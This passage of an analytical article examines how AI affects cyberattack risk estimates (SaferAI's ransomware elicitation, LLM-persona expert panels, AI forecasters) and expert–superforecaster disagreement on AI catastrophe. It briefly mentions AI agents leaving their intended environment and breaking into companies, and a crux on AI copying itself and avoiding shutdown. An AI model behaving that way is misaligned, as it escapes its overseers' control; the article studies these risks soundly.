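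The panel's discussion suggests another reason, that the quantities depend on how criminals behave. Some experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, once the most active operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known group. Others expected newcomers to manage without an operator by using old code that anyone can download. The experts agreed that AI could help a gang find flaws and write exploits faster. They did not know whether the gang would then attack more often or hold back to avoid the police, which security engineers have no obvious advantage in predicting.

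Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it, and should give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always grew with the distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts tended strongly to give wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, while others showed almost no such tendency.

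This correlation doesn't show who was right, as Murray and colleagues point out, because the whole group could be far from the truth. An expert with special knowledge of ransomware gangs might also have good reason to be confident in an estimate that no one else shares. Cooke's seed questions would have been a better test of accuracy. Some experts may have made mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, which would mean that AI made the attackers much worse. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability. The simulation picks each expert equally often, so one person's error affects about a ninth of the results.

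At least three-quarters of the losses simulated from the nine experts' answers were below the mean, because a small share were extremely large. The headline increase in expected loss therefore depends heavily on the experts' most pessimistic combinations of answers, and leaving out one or two experts could change it considerably.

### Nine scenarios, mostly without human experts

The ransomware attack was one of nine scenarios that SaferAI modelled. The others ranged from an amateur tricking a company into paying a false invoice to a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs. Two involved sabotage of electricity companies, one small and one large. In seven of the nine, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The false-invoice scenario had the largest increase, because LLMs can already write personalised emails and collect information about targets.

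Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of these scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of an LLM told to answer as a malware analyst, an intelligence analyst and so on. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts predicted much smaller increases than the nine human experts did.

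The figure of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because SaferAI included only scenarios where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A fairer count would also include types of attack that AI probably doesn't affect.

The simulated experts' ranges push the estimates in the opposite direction. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected loss went down with AI. The simulated experts wrote that current AI tools could mislead skilled hackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. With the formula above, a range from 1 to 40 gangs around a best guess of 10 has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but gives a range from 5 to 15, the mean falls by about a quarter,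 to 10, even though the expert doesn't think that AI changes anything. The same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

The results for the ransomware scenario, again from the simulated experts, show how wide the distributions are:

| AI that the gangs can use | 5% of outcomes below | Most likely loss per year | 5% of outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best LLMs of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
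| An LLM that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss of $103 million isn't comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. The difference between the rows is more informative because the same procedure produced both, and it suggests that the most likely loss would roughly double. Murray and colleagues describe all their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think comparisons can still help defenders set priorities. Across the scenarios, none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running their code there and causing the final damage.

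### Which estimates apply to today's AI?

The researchers labelled the capability level in the first row "state of the art" and the level in the second "saturated". The labels depend on two benchmarks. One is Cybench, and the other is BountyBench, which contains real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The best scores rose quickly in the period that the researchers considered:

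- On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic gave it.
- On BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% in February 2025, and a coding system that ran on OpenAI's o3 later solved 12.5%.

The estimates for "state of the art" AI therefore refer to October 2025, and they describe an LLM considerably weaker than the best ones available even then. The BountyBench leaderboard had no results for the newest LLMs. The human experts had also rated only five tasks per benchmark, so the researchers had to round down to the nearest rated task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench corresponded to tasks that take the fastest human team about 45 minutes, but the researchers had to use the estimates for a task that takes 11 minutes.

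If benchmark scores kept rising at near their 2025 pace, the saturated estimates are probably the better guide for late 2026, at least for the five factors that Murray and colleagues tied to Cybench. These are moving through the network, encrypting the files, extracting a payment, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. The other five factors depend on BountyBench, where LLMs started much lower, so their values may lie between the October 2025 estimates and the saturated ones. The October 2025 estimates are best read as a lower bound on what the panel would say about current AI. The saturated estimates aren't an upper bound, since an LLM that solves every task may be able to do much more than the tasks require.

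Turning a benchmark score into a capability level also involves a rather arbitrary step. Murray and colleagues ranked the BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, partly with the help of an LLM. The tasks o3 had solved were ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated o3 as if it could solve only the 14 easiest tasks. But o3 had failed most of those and solved three much harder ones. An expert who imagines an AI that reliably solves the easy tasks and never the hard ones is therefore estimating the effect of a system with different abilities from o3's.

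Some factors are also only weakly linked to the benchmarks. No available test measured how well an LLM negotiates a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. Many of the human experts found it hard to estimate this step's probability from the puzzles, and it was among those they disagreed on most.

### What the factor model leaves out

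All nine scenarios begin with people who have decided to attack someone. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, could also break into a company without anyone deciding to attack it, for instance while the agent's developer is testing it. The model leaves out this loss because it multiplies the other factors by the number of attackers, which here is zero. Murray and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with human attackers who would be new to a type of target, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant. The baseline is zero, so experts can't say by what factor AI would raise it and must estimate the number of attackers directly. For AI agents, a panel would need different factors, perhaps the number of times developers run such agents, the chance that an agent leaves its intended environment, and the damage when it does.

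The model also keeps defenses fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, but defenders can use the same LLMs to find and repair flaws. If this reduced a gang's chance of getting into a network from 60% to 40%, it would cancel a 1.5-fold increase in the number of attempts.

The researchers also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities, because the developer's safeguards don't work or because the gang uses an open-weight LLM without them. If only half of the gangs could get such access, about half of the added loss from existing gangs would disappear. A developer needs to know the share of gangs with full access to judge whether its safeguards are worth the cost.

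Rare disasters are probably the most serious omission for catastrophic risk. The experts estimated the average damage of a successful attack and their uncertainty about it, but people asked for an average tend to think of a typical case. If 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost $0.8 million each and one shuts down a hospital network or a port at a cost of $2 billion, the average is $2.8 million. An expert who thought only of ordinary attacks would miss more than two-thirds of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these extreme outcomes separately.

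### Forecasts of the losses that the FBI reports

Almost none of the quantities in the SaferAI studies can be observed directly, but the Forecasting Research Institute has asked for forecasts of a published figure, the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI. It surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that these losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table shows the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

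| Year of the losses | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

For the rapid scenario, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would reach $93 billion or more.

Both sets of forecasts imply that cybercrime losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses doubled in the three years to 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would exceed $80 billion in 2031, which is above the median forecast even for rapid AI progress. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, because fast growth rarely lasts and two years of data are a weak basis for a trend. But they may also have stayed too close to the latest figure, as people often do. Unlike most forecasts about AI risk, these can be checked against reported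 losses in 2031.

The forecasts for 2031 differ by 52% between the two scenarios, but rapid AI progress would not necessarily cause that much extra loss. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, which can't affect losses in 2026, yet the forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion. The experts must have reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have better AI in 2026. Like Fay in the epidemic example, they treated the scenario partly as a sign of other things.

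The forecasts will also be hard to score. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the other, and AI in 2030 may well be somewhere between the two. The FBI's total also depends on how many victims report their losses. The figure for 2026 will be the first useful check. If it falls far outside the range from $25 billion to $31 billion, the panel will have misjudged losses even for the year in which it made its forecasts.

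Accurate forecasts of the FBI's total would not confirm SaferAI's estimates, because many panellists expected losses to come mainly from deception, through deepfakes (fake recordings of real people) and personalised messages, while most of SaferAI's scenarios involve breaking into computers. SaferAI could make its own estimates easier to check by also asking its experts a question with a public answer, such as what total ransom payments Chainalysis will report for the following year. An expert who expects AI to multiply ransomware losses should also expect that total to rise, and within about a year the researchers would know whose answers to trust a little more.

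## Can language models stand in for the experts?

SaferAI had human estimates of AI's effect for only one of its nine cyberattack scenarios, because suitable experts are scarce and the work takes a long time. Each panellist made 50 estimates for that scenario, twice, over weeks or months, and all nine scenarios needed thousands. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. When they reran the malware pilot with an LLM in place of the experts, it took five minutes and cost $1.69. The ransomware questionnaire took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

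An LLM can also answer the same question twice without remembering its first answer, which no human expert can do. So an analyst can remove one piece of evidence, ask again, and see how much the answer changes.

### Two ways to build the panel

Both designs use personas, which are short descriptions of invented experts. The researchers put a persona at the start of the LLM's instructions and ask the LLM to answer as that person would.

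Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five personas. For each factor in the risk model, the LLM received the baseline estimate and a benchmark task. It broke the task into steps, judged how hard they were, made a first estimate of the uplift, considered what its range implied, and gave its final figures. The researchers tried a second round, in which the personas saw one another's answers, but used only one round because the second didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

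Lorenz and Fritz kept Delphi's rounds but used LLM personas in place of experts, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. They ran the procedure separately with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between rounds, another copy of the LLM acted as mediator and summarised the spread of the estimates and the main arguments, without recommending a value. The result was the mean of the final estimates.

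### How simulated experts compared with human ones

Nine human experts had already answered the same questions about the ransomware scenario. The probabilities from SaferAI's simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimate of the increase in total loss was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. Two quantities that are each 70% lower are enough to cause such a gap, because multiplying them gives 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human figure.

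The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks. Humans and LLMs started from the same baselines, and probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%. Someone who repeated the baselines might also have come fairly close to the human estimates.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did. They also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they were told that the AI could do every task up to the harder one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the LLM's estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking did, or reflected whether a task resembled the attack. The human experts, who saw all the tasks at once, may have felt that their estimates should rise with difficulty.

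Murray and colleagues concluded that LLMs behave like the more conservative human experts, so their estimates for the other eight scenarios may be too low. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked their two panels the same ransomware questions, the results differed in opposite directions. The table gives the median final-round answers for an AI that solves every benchmark task.

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
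|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the humans and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. Both LLMs listed the same obstacles to growth, such as the police and the limited number of places in ransomware operations. GPT-5.1 described the AI as a skilled assistant for existing gangs, while Opus 4.1 predicted that it would open the technical side of the crime to many more people. The human experts were divided on the same question. The LLM panel's answer depended largely on which company's model the researchers chose, which they could not have learned by running only one.

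### A gap that came from the wording

The LLMs and the human experts seemed to disagree about threefold on the size of the ransom. According to the question sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The quantity to estimate was the average ransom over all successful attacks. Four of the five personas in each LLM panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts all started from $550,000, which was the intended reading because the model included the chance of payment as a separate step.

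Most of the apparent disagreement came from different readings of the question rather than different beliefs about crime. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear that it meant victims who pay, every persona's estimate for the weakest AI fell within 6% of $550,000. For the strongest AI, GPT-5.1's median was $700,000 and the humans' was $750,000, although Opus 4.1's estimates still went as high as $1 million.

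The same misreading may explain part of SaferAI's result, since $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. This is a guess, and the misreading couldn't explain a tenfold gap in total loss, because recovery costs make up most of the damage in that scenario.

The second round made the error worse. One Opus persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. The mediator's summary gave a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The persona called itself an outlier and moved to $275,000. Sackman accused Delphi of producing this kind of agreement among people. In an IDEA workshop, somebody would probably have asked why one estimate was three times the others, and the group would have found the ambiguity. The GPT-5.1 persona that had read the question correctly kept its answer and explained that the others seemed to be mixing in the chance of payment, but the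 rest of its panel did not adopt its reading.

LLM panellists also refer to the group far more often than people do. Lorenz and Fritz had another LLM sort 1,862 written reasons from the ransomware study by type of argument. The humans mentioned the panel's average or feedback in 0.6% of their reasons, GPT-5.1 in 46% and Opus 4.1 in 50%. The first round had no feedback, so nearly every second-round reason from the LLMs must have mentioned the average or feedback. The humans had discussed their estimates aloud and may not have bothered to mention the group in writing.

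The reasons given for the estimates were a poor guide to the numbers. After Lorenz and Fritz accounted for the panel and question each estimate came from, the kinds of argument explained only another 1.8% of the variation in uplift. The $165,000 starting point wasn't in Opus 4.1's written reasons and appeared only in the longer record of its intermediate reasoning. An organiser who kept only the written reasons would have missed the cause of the error.

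### Predicting scores that are already known

Nobody can check how many gangs an AI would attract, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, in which agents write programs that trigger known software flaws. They hid one score at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the remaining scores and a description of each agent. These tests had a single round, so they provide no evidence about the mediator or the revisions.

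In the revised version of the paper, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two LLMs. On Cybench, the average error was under five percentage points. Memory can't explain this accuracy, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the same scores without any supporting evidence, and the predictions were nearly as good for agents whose results appeared after the LLM's training data ended.

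When the researchers withheld all names and descriptions and left only the numbers, the correlation in the first version of the tests fell to about zero or below on Cybench, but only to between 0.5 and 0.7 on CyberGym. It was still about 0.82 on BountyBench, because each agent has three scores there and the remaining numbers give a good idea of the missing one. Lorenz and Fritz take the drop as a sign that the estimates respond properly to evidence. The drop also shows that on Cybench this evidence was mostly the models' identities. Claude 3 Opus solved 10% of Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20% and Claude 4 Opus about 38%. Anyone who knows the order in which Anthropic released these models can place a missing score between its neighbours. The Cybench test therefore mostly measures knowledge of how good different AI models are, and LLMs have read a great deal about that.

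The simple baseline for the LLMs on Cybench and CyberGym was also very weak. It predicted each hidden score as the average of the others. The higher the hidden score, the lower the average of the rest, so its predictions always have a correlation of −1 with the true scores. A baseline that used release dates would have been stronger.

The LLMs' ranges did much worse than their best guesses. The LLM panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. People also make their ranges too narrow, as Morgan found, but a range that misses the true value more than half the time is of little use in a model of rare, large losses.

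### Does passing the tests justify using the estimates?

Lorenz and Fritz argue that although nobody can verify an estimate of an attacker's success, one can check whether the estimator fails tests that any reliable estimator would pass. They propose testing whether its estimates match known quantities and whether they respond sensibly to evidence. They treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence.

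Passing the benchmark test is weaker evidence of reliability the more easily an unreliable estimator could also pass. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an LLM panel is reliable about attackers, and a reliable panel would certainly pass. If an unreliable panel would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to 91%. If an unreliable panel would pass 60% of the time, her confidence rises only to 63%. The second case seems closer to the truth, since somebody could do well on the test without knowing anything about criminals.

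In the ransomware results, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had similar scores on the benchmark tests, but their estimates of the number of gangs differed more than sixfold. At least one estimate must be badly wrong, and the benchmark scores don't indicate which. In the first version of the paper, Lorenz and Fritz also required stated ranges to contain the truth about as often as they should, and called failure on either test disqualifying. Some of the ranges failed by that standard.

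An LLM panel that responds to new evidence may also respond by the wrong amount. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which ice-sheet specialists estimated future sea-level rise, using LLM personas in place of the specialists. They then gave the GPT-5.1 panel measurements made after 2018, which put each ice sheet's contribution to sea level 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres above the earlier trend, with margins of error several times larger. The panel lowered its median estimates by about 20%, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres for the year 2300 in the warmer scenario. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this change is the right size. A few years of measurements so close to the trend seem weak grounds for lowering a forecast for 2300 by 24 centimetres.

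How closely a language model agrees with human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. The LLM panel therefore reproduced one side of an unresolved argument, and its estimates must have been at least 11.6 points away on average from those of Group B, which thought that hacking puzzles provide little evidence about real attacks.

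Five personas are also not five independent experts. If k estimators have equally large errors, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is worth as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With five personas and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2 experts. With 14 personas it is still 1.2. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but Lorenz and Fritz's own experiment suggests that the correlation is high. When they replaced all five security specialists in the malware study with identical superforecaster personas, the estimates moved by only two or three percentage points. They take this to mean that the Delphi procedure matters more than the personas. It could equally mean that neither matters much and that the underlying LLM determines the answer, which would fit SaferAI's finding that a second round added nothing. A panel made up of different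 companies' LLMs would be more varied, though they all learn from much of the same text.

Human panels have not passed such tests either, and the realistic alternative to a simulated panel is often no estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that LLMs only have to match human experts to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that people should estimate the most important quantities and LLMs should estimate the rest. This requires knowing in advance which quantities matter most. The number of attackers, on which the LLMs differed most, is clearly one of them.

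LLM panels can already be used more safely to test a questionnaire before human experts see it. SaferAI could have spent about $11 to learn that its ransom question could be read in two ways, and corrected it before nine specialists worked for weeks on the answers. Disagreement within an LLM panel can help find such problems even if all the panel's numbers are wrong.

### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

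On ordinary resolvable questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The summer 2026 difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be around six points in either direction, which is still much smaller than the 2025 gap.

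The average bot is much weaker than the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. As with Cooke's method, choosing forecasters by their record worked better than averaging everyone.

Other comparisons give similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks LLMs are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He has since worked with a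 company that builds AI forecasters.

The ForecastBench comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems answer different, later questions and get many attempts. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its points are sound. They apply less to the Metaculus results, where people and bots forecast in the same season.

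Risk models mostly need conditional forecasts, and there is less evidence that AI makes these well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals top humans on traditional questions but treats its skill at conditional ones as an open problem. He reports that AI did significantly worse on them in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Today's systems may do better, but a good answer to "Will ransom payments rise next year?" doesn't guarantee a good answer to "How many gangs would there be if AI could solve every task in this benchmark?" An organiser could put both questions to the same AI forecasters, score the first after a year, and give less weight to the forecasters that got it wrong.

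## Why do experts and superforecasters disagree about AI catastrophe, and does discussion help?

In the 2025 survey on epidemics, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. They were much further apart in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. The two groups had four months to discuss such questions and could win money by persuading each other.

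### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 169 participants. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or threats to human survival in general. They debated 59 questions in four stages, as Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes:

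1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. The merged teams saw one another's forecasts and arguments and revised a last time.

Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute was testing whether this second skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. But more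 than half of the participants were superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate could do well by assuming that others agreed.

The table shows the final medians for events before 2100. The pathogen figures, from Williams, compare superforecasters with biology experts. The AI figures, from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), compare superforecasters with AI experts.

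| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| AI kills at least 10% | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

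Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about more extreme events. Their forecasts for smaller events were close, and sometimes the superforecasters were more worried. They expected 0.68 laboratory escapes of a pathogen causing over 1,000 deaths by 2050, while the biology experts expected 0.5.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The gap grew on extinction from an engineered pathogen, where the superforecasters' median fell about tenfold between the first survey and the last and the experts' median rose slightly. The institute kept this question out of the discussions for fear that written arguments would contain dangerous information, so debate can't directly explain the change.

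The change in the biology experts' median means little because the group was so small. It had 14 members, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the last survey. The 1% in the table is therefore one person's answer, the fourth-highest of the seven.

The biology experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. According to Clancy's table, they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or some 80 million people, by 2050. But their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by then was zero. Both can be true only if nearly all of the 8% comes from something other than an attack by a state or a group. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a route that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for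 each route.

### A second attempt with more time and fewer people

Critics of the tournament thought the participants had not really engaged with one another. Participants commenting on the institute's announcement recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of over a week for a reply. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before.

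The institute designed its next study to address these complaints. The study ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024. They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also chose a concerned group of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

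Participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

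At the end, the groups were almost as far apart as at the start:

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

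When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists, so misunderstanding the arguments doesn't seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. The size of the gap between them is a poor measure of how divided the field is, because the organisers chose participants because they disagreed.

### How much could events before 2030 settle?

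The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the catastrophe. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each, except for four that got about an hour.

To compare the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each answer would remove. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the crux. A person's uncertainty about U is

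H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is her probability for U. This is zero if she is certain and largest at 50%. The value of learning whether C happens is the uncertainty she has now minus the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards:

value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

A concerned participant might put the probability of the catastrophe at 25% and the probability of a crux at 20%. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The formula gives this crux a value of only about 5% of her present uncertainty, though either change may sound large. The median concerned participant's best crux had about the same value. The median sceptic's best crux had a value of nearly 10% of the sceptic's uncertainty, which was much smaller.

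One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, but the concerned median would be 25%, leaving a gap of 24 percentage points. Averaged over both outcomes, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5.

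Arithmetic partly explains why no crux did better. As with the epidemic forecasts, a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore think it at most 10% likely that she will see evidence that raises her estimate to 1%. The 5% is also the effect of one crux at a time, and nobody asked what effect several surprises would have together. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, have since tried another way of finding informative questions, in which experts build a branching set of them.

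Each group's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five well-known researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics would go from 0.1% to 1% if the tournament's superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI to 5% or more. Some popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would reach 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

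### Has the divide narrowed since?

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's standing panel, which also made the cybercrime forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

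In the ninth wave of its survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this major harm event a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert and superforecaster both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a one-in-six chance of a major harm event by 2031 for both groups, a forecast that can be checked fairly soon.

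On a global catastrophe caused by AI, the institute's summary gives the experts' medians only:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The agreement between experts and superforecasters on the harm event is poor evidence that they now disagree less about catastrophe. The smallest harm event kills 50 people, while the smallest global catastrophe kills about 800 million, some 16 million times as many. The two groups were already close on smaller events in 2022, so their agreement comes mostly from being asked about a smaller event.

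The catastrophe question has the same threshold as in 2022, so the experts' answers can be compared. The tournament's AI experts gave 12%, higher than the panel's figure even for rapid progress. An overall forecast from the panel would presumably lie between its figures for slow and rapid progress, and so below 10%. If the superforecasters still answer about 2%, the gap has shrunk, but probably because the institute asked different experts. To find out whether anyone has changed their mind, the institute would have to ask the 2022 participants again.

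Definitions can affect estimates more than the choice of panel. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts gave catastrophe at most a 1% chance for the same year. But the 272-expert study counted $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, as a catastrophe.

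### What the two sides disagree about

The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still need people.

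Much of the dispute is about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) treats this as one of the study's more thought-provoking results. However, the set included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so the near-agreement comes from the broader definition as well as the longer period.

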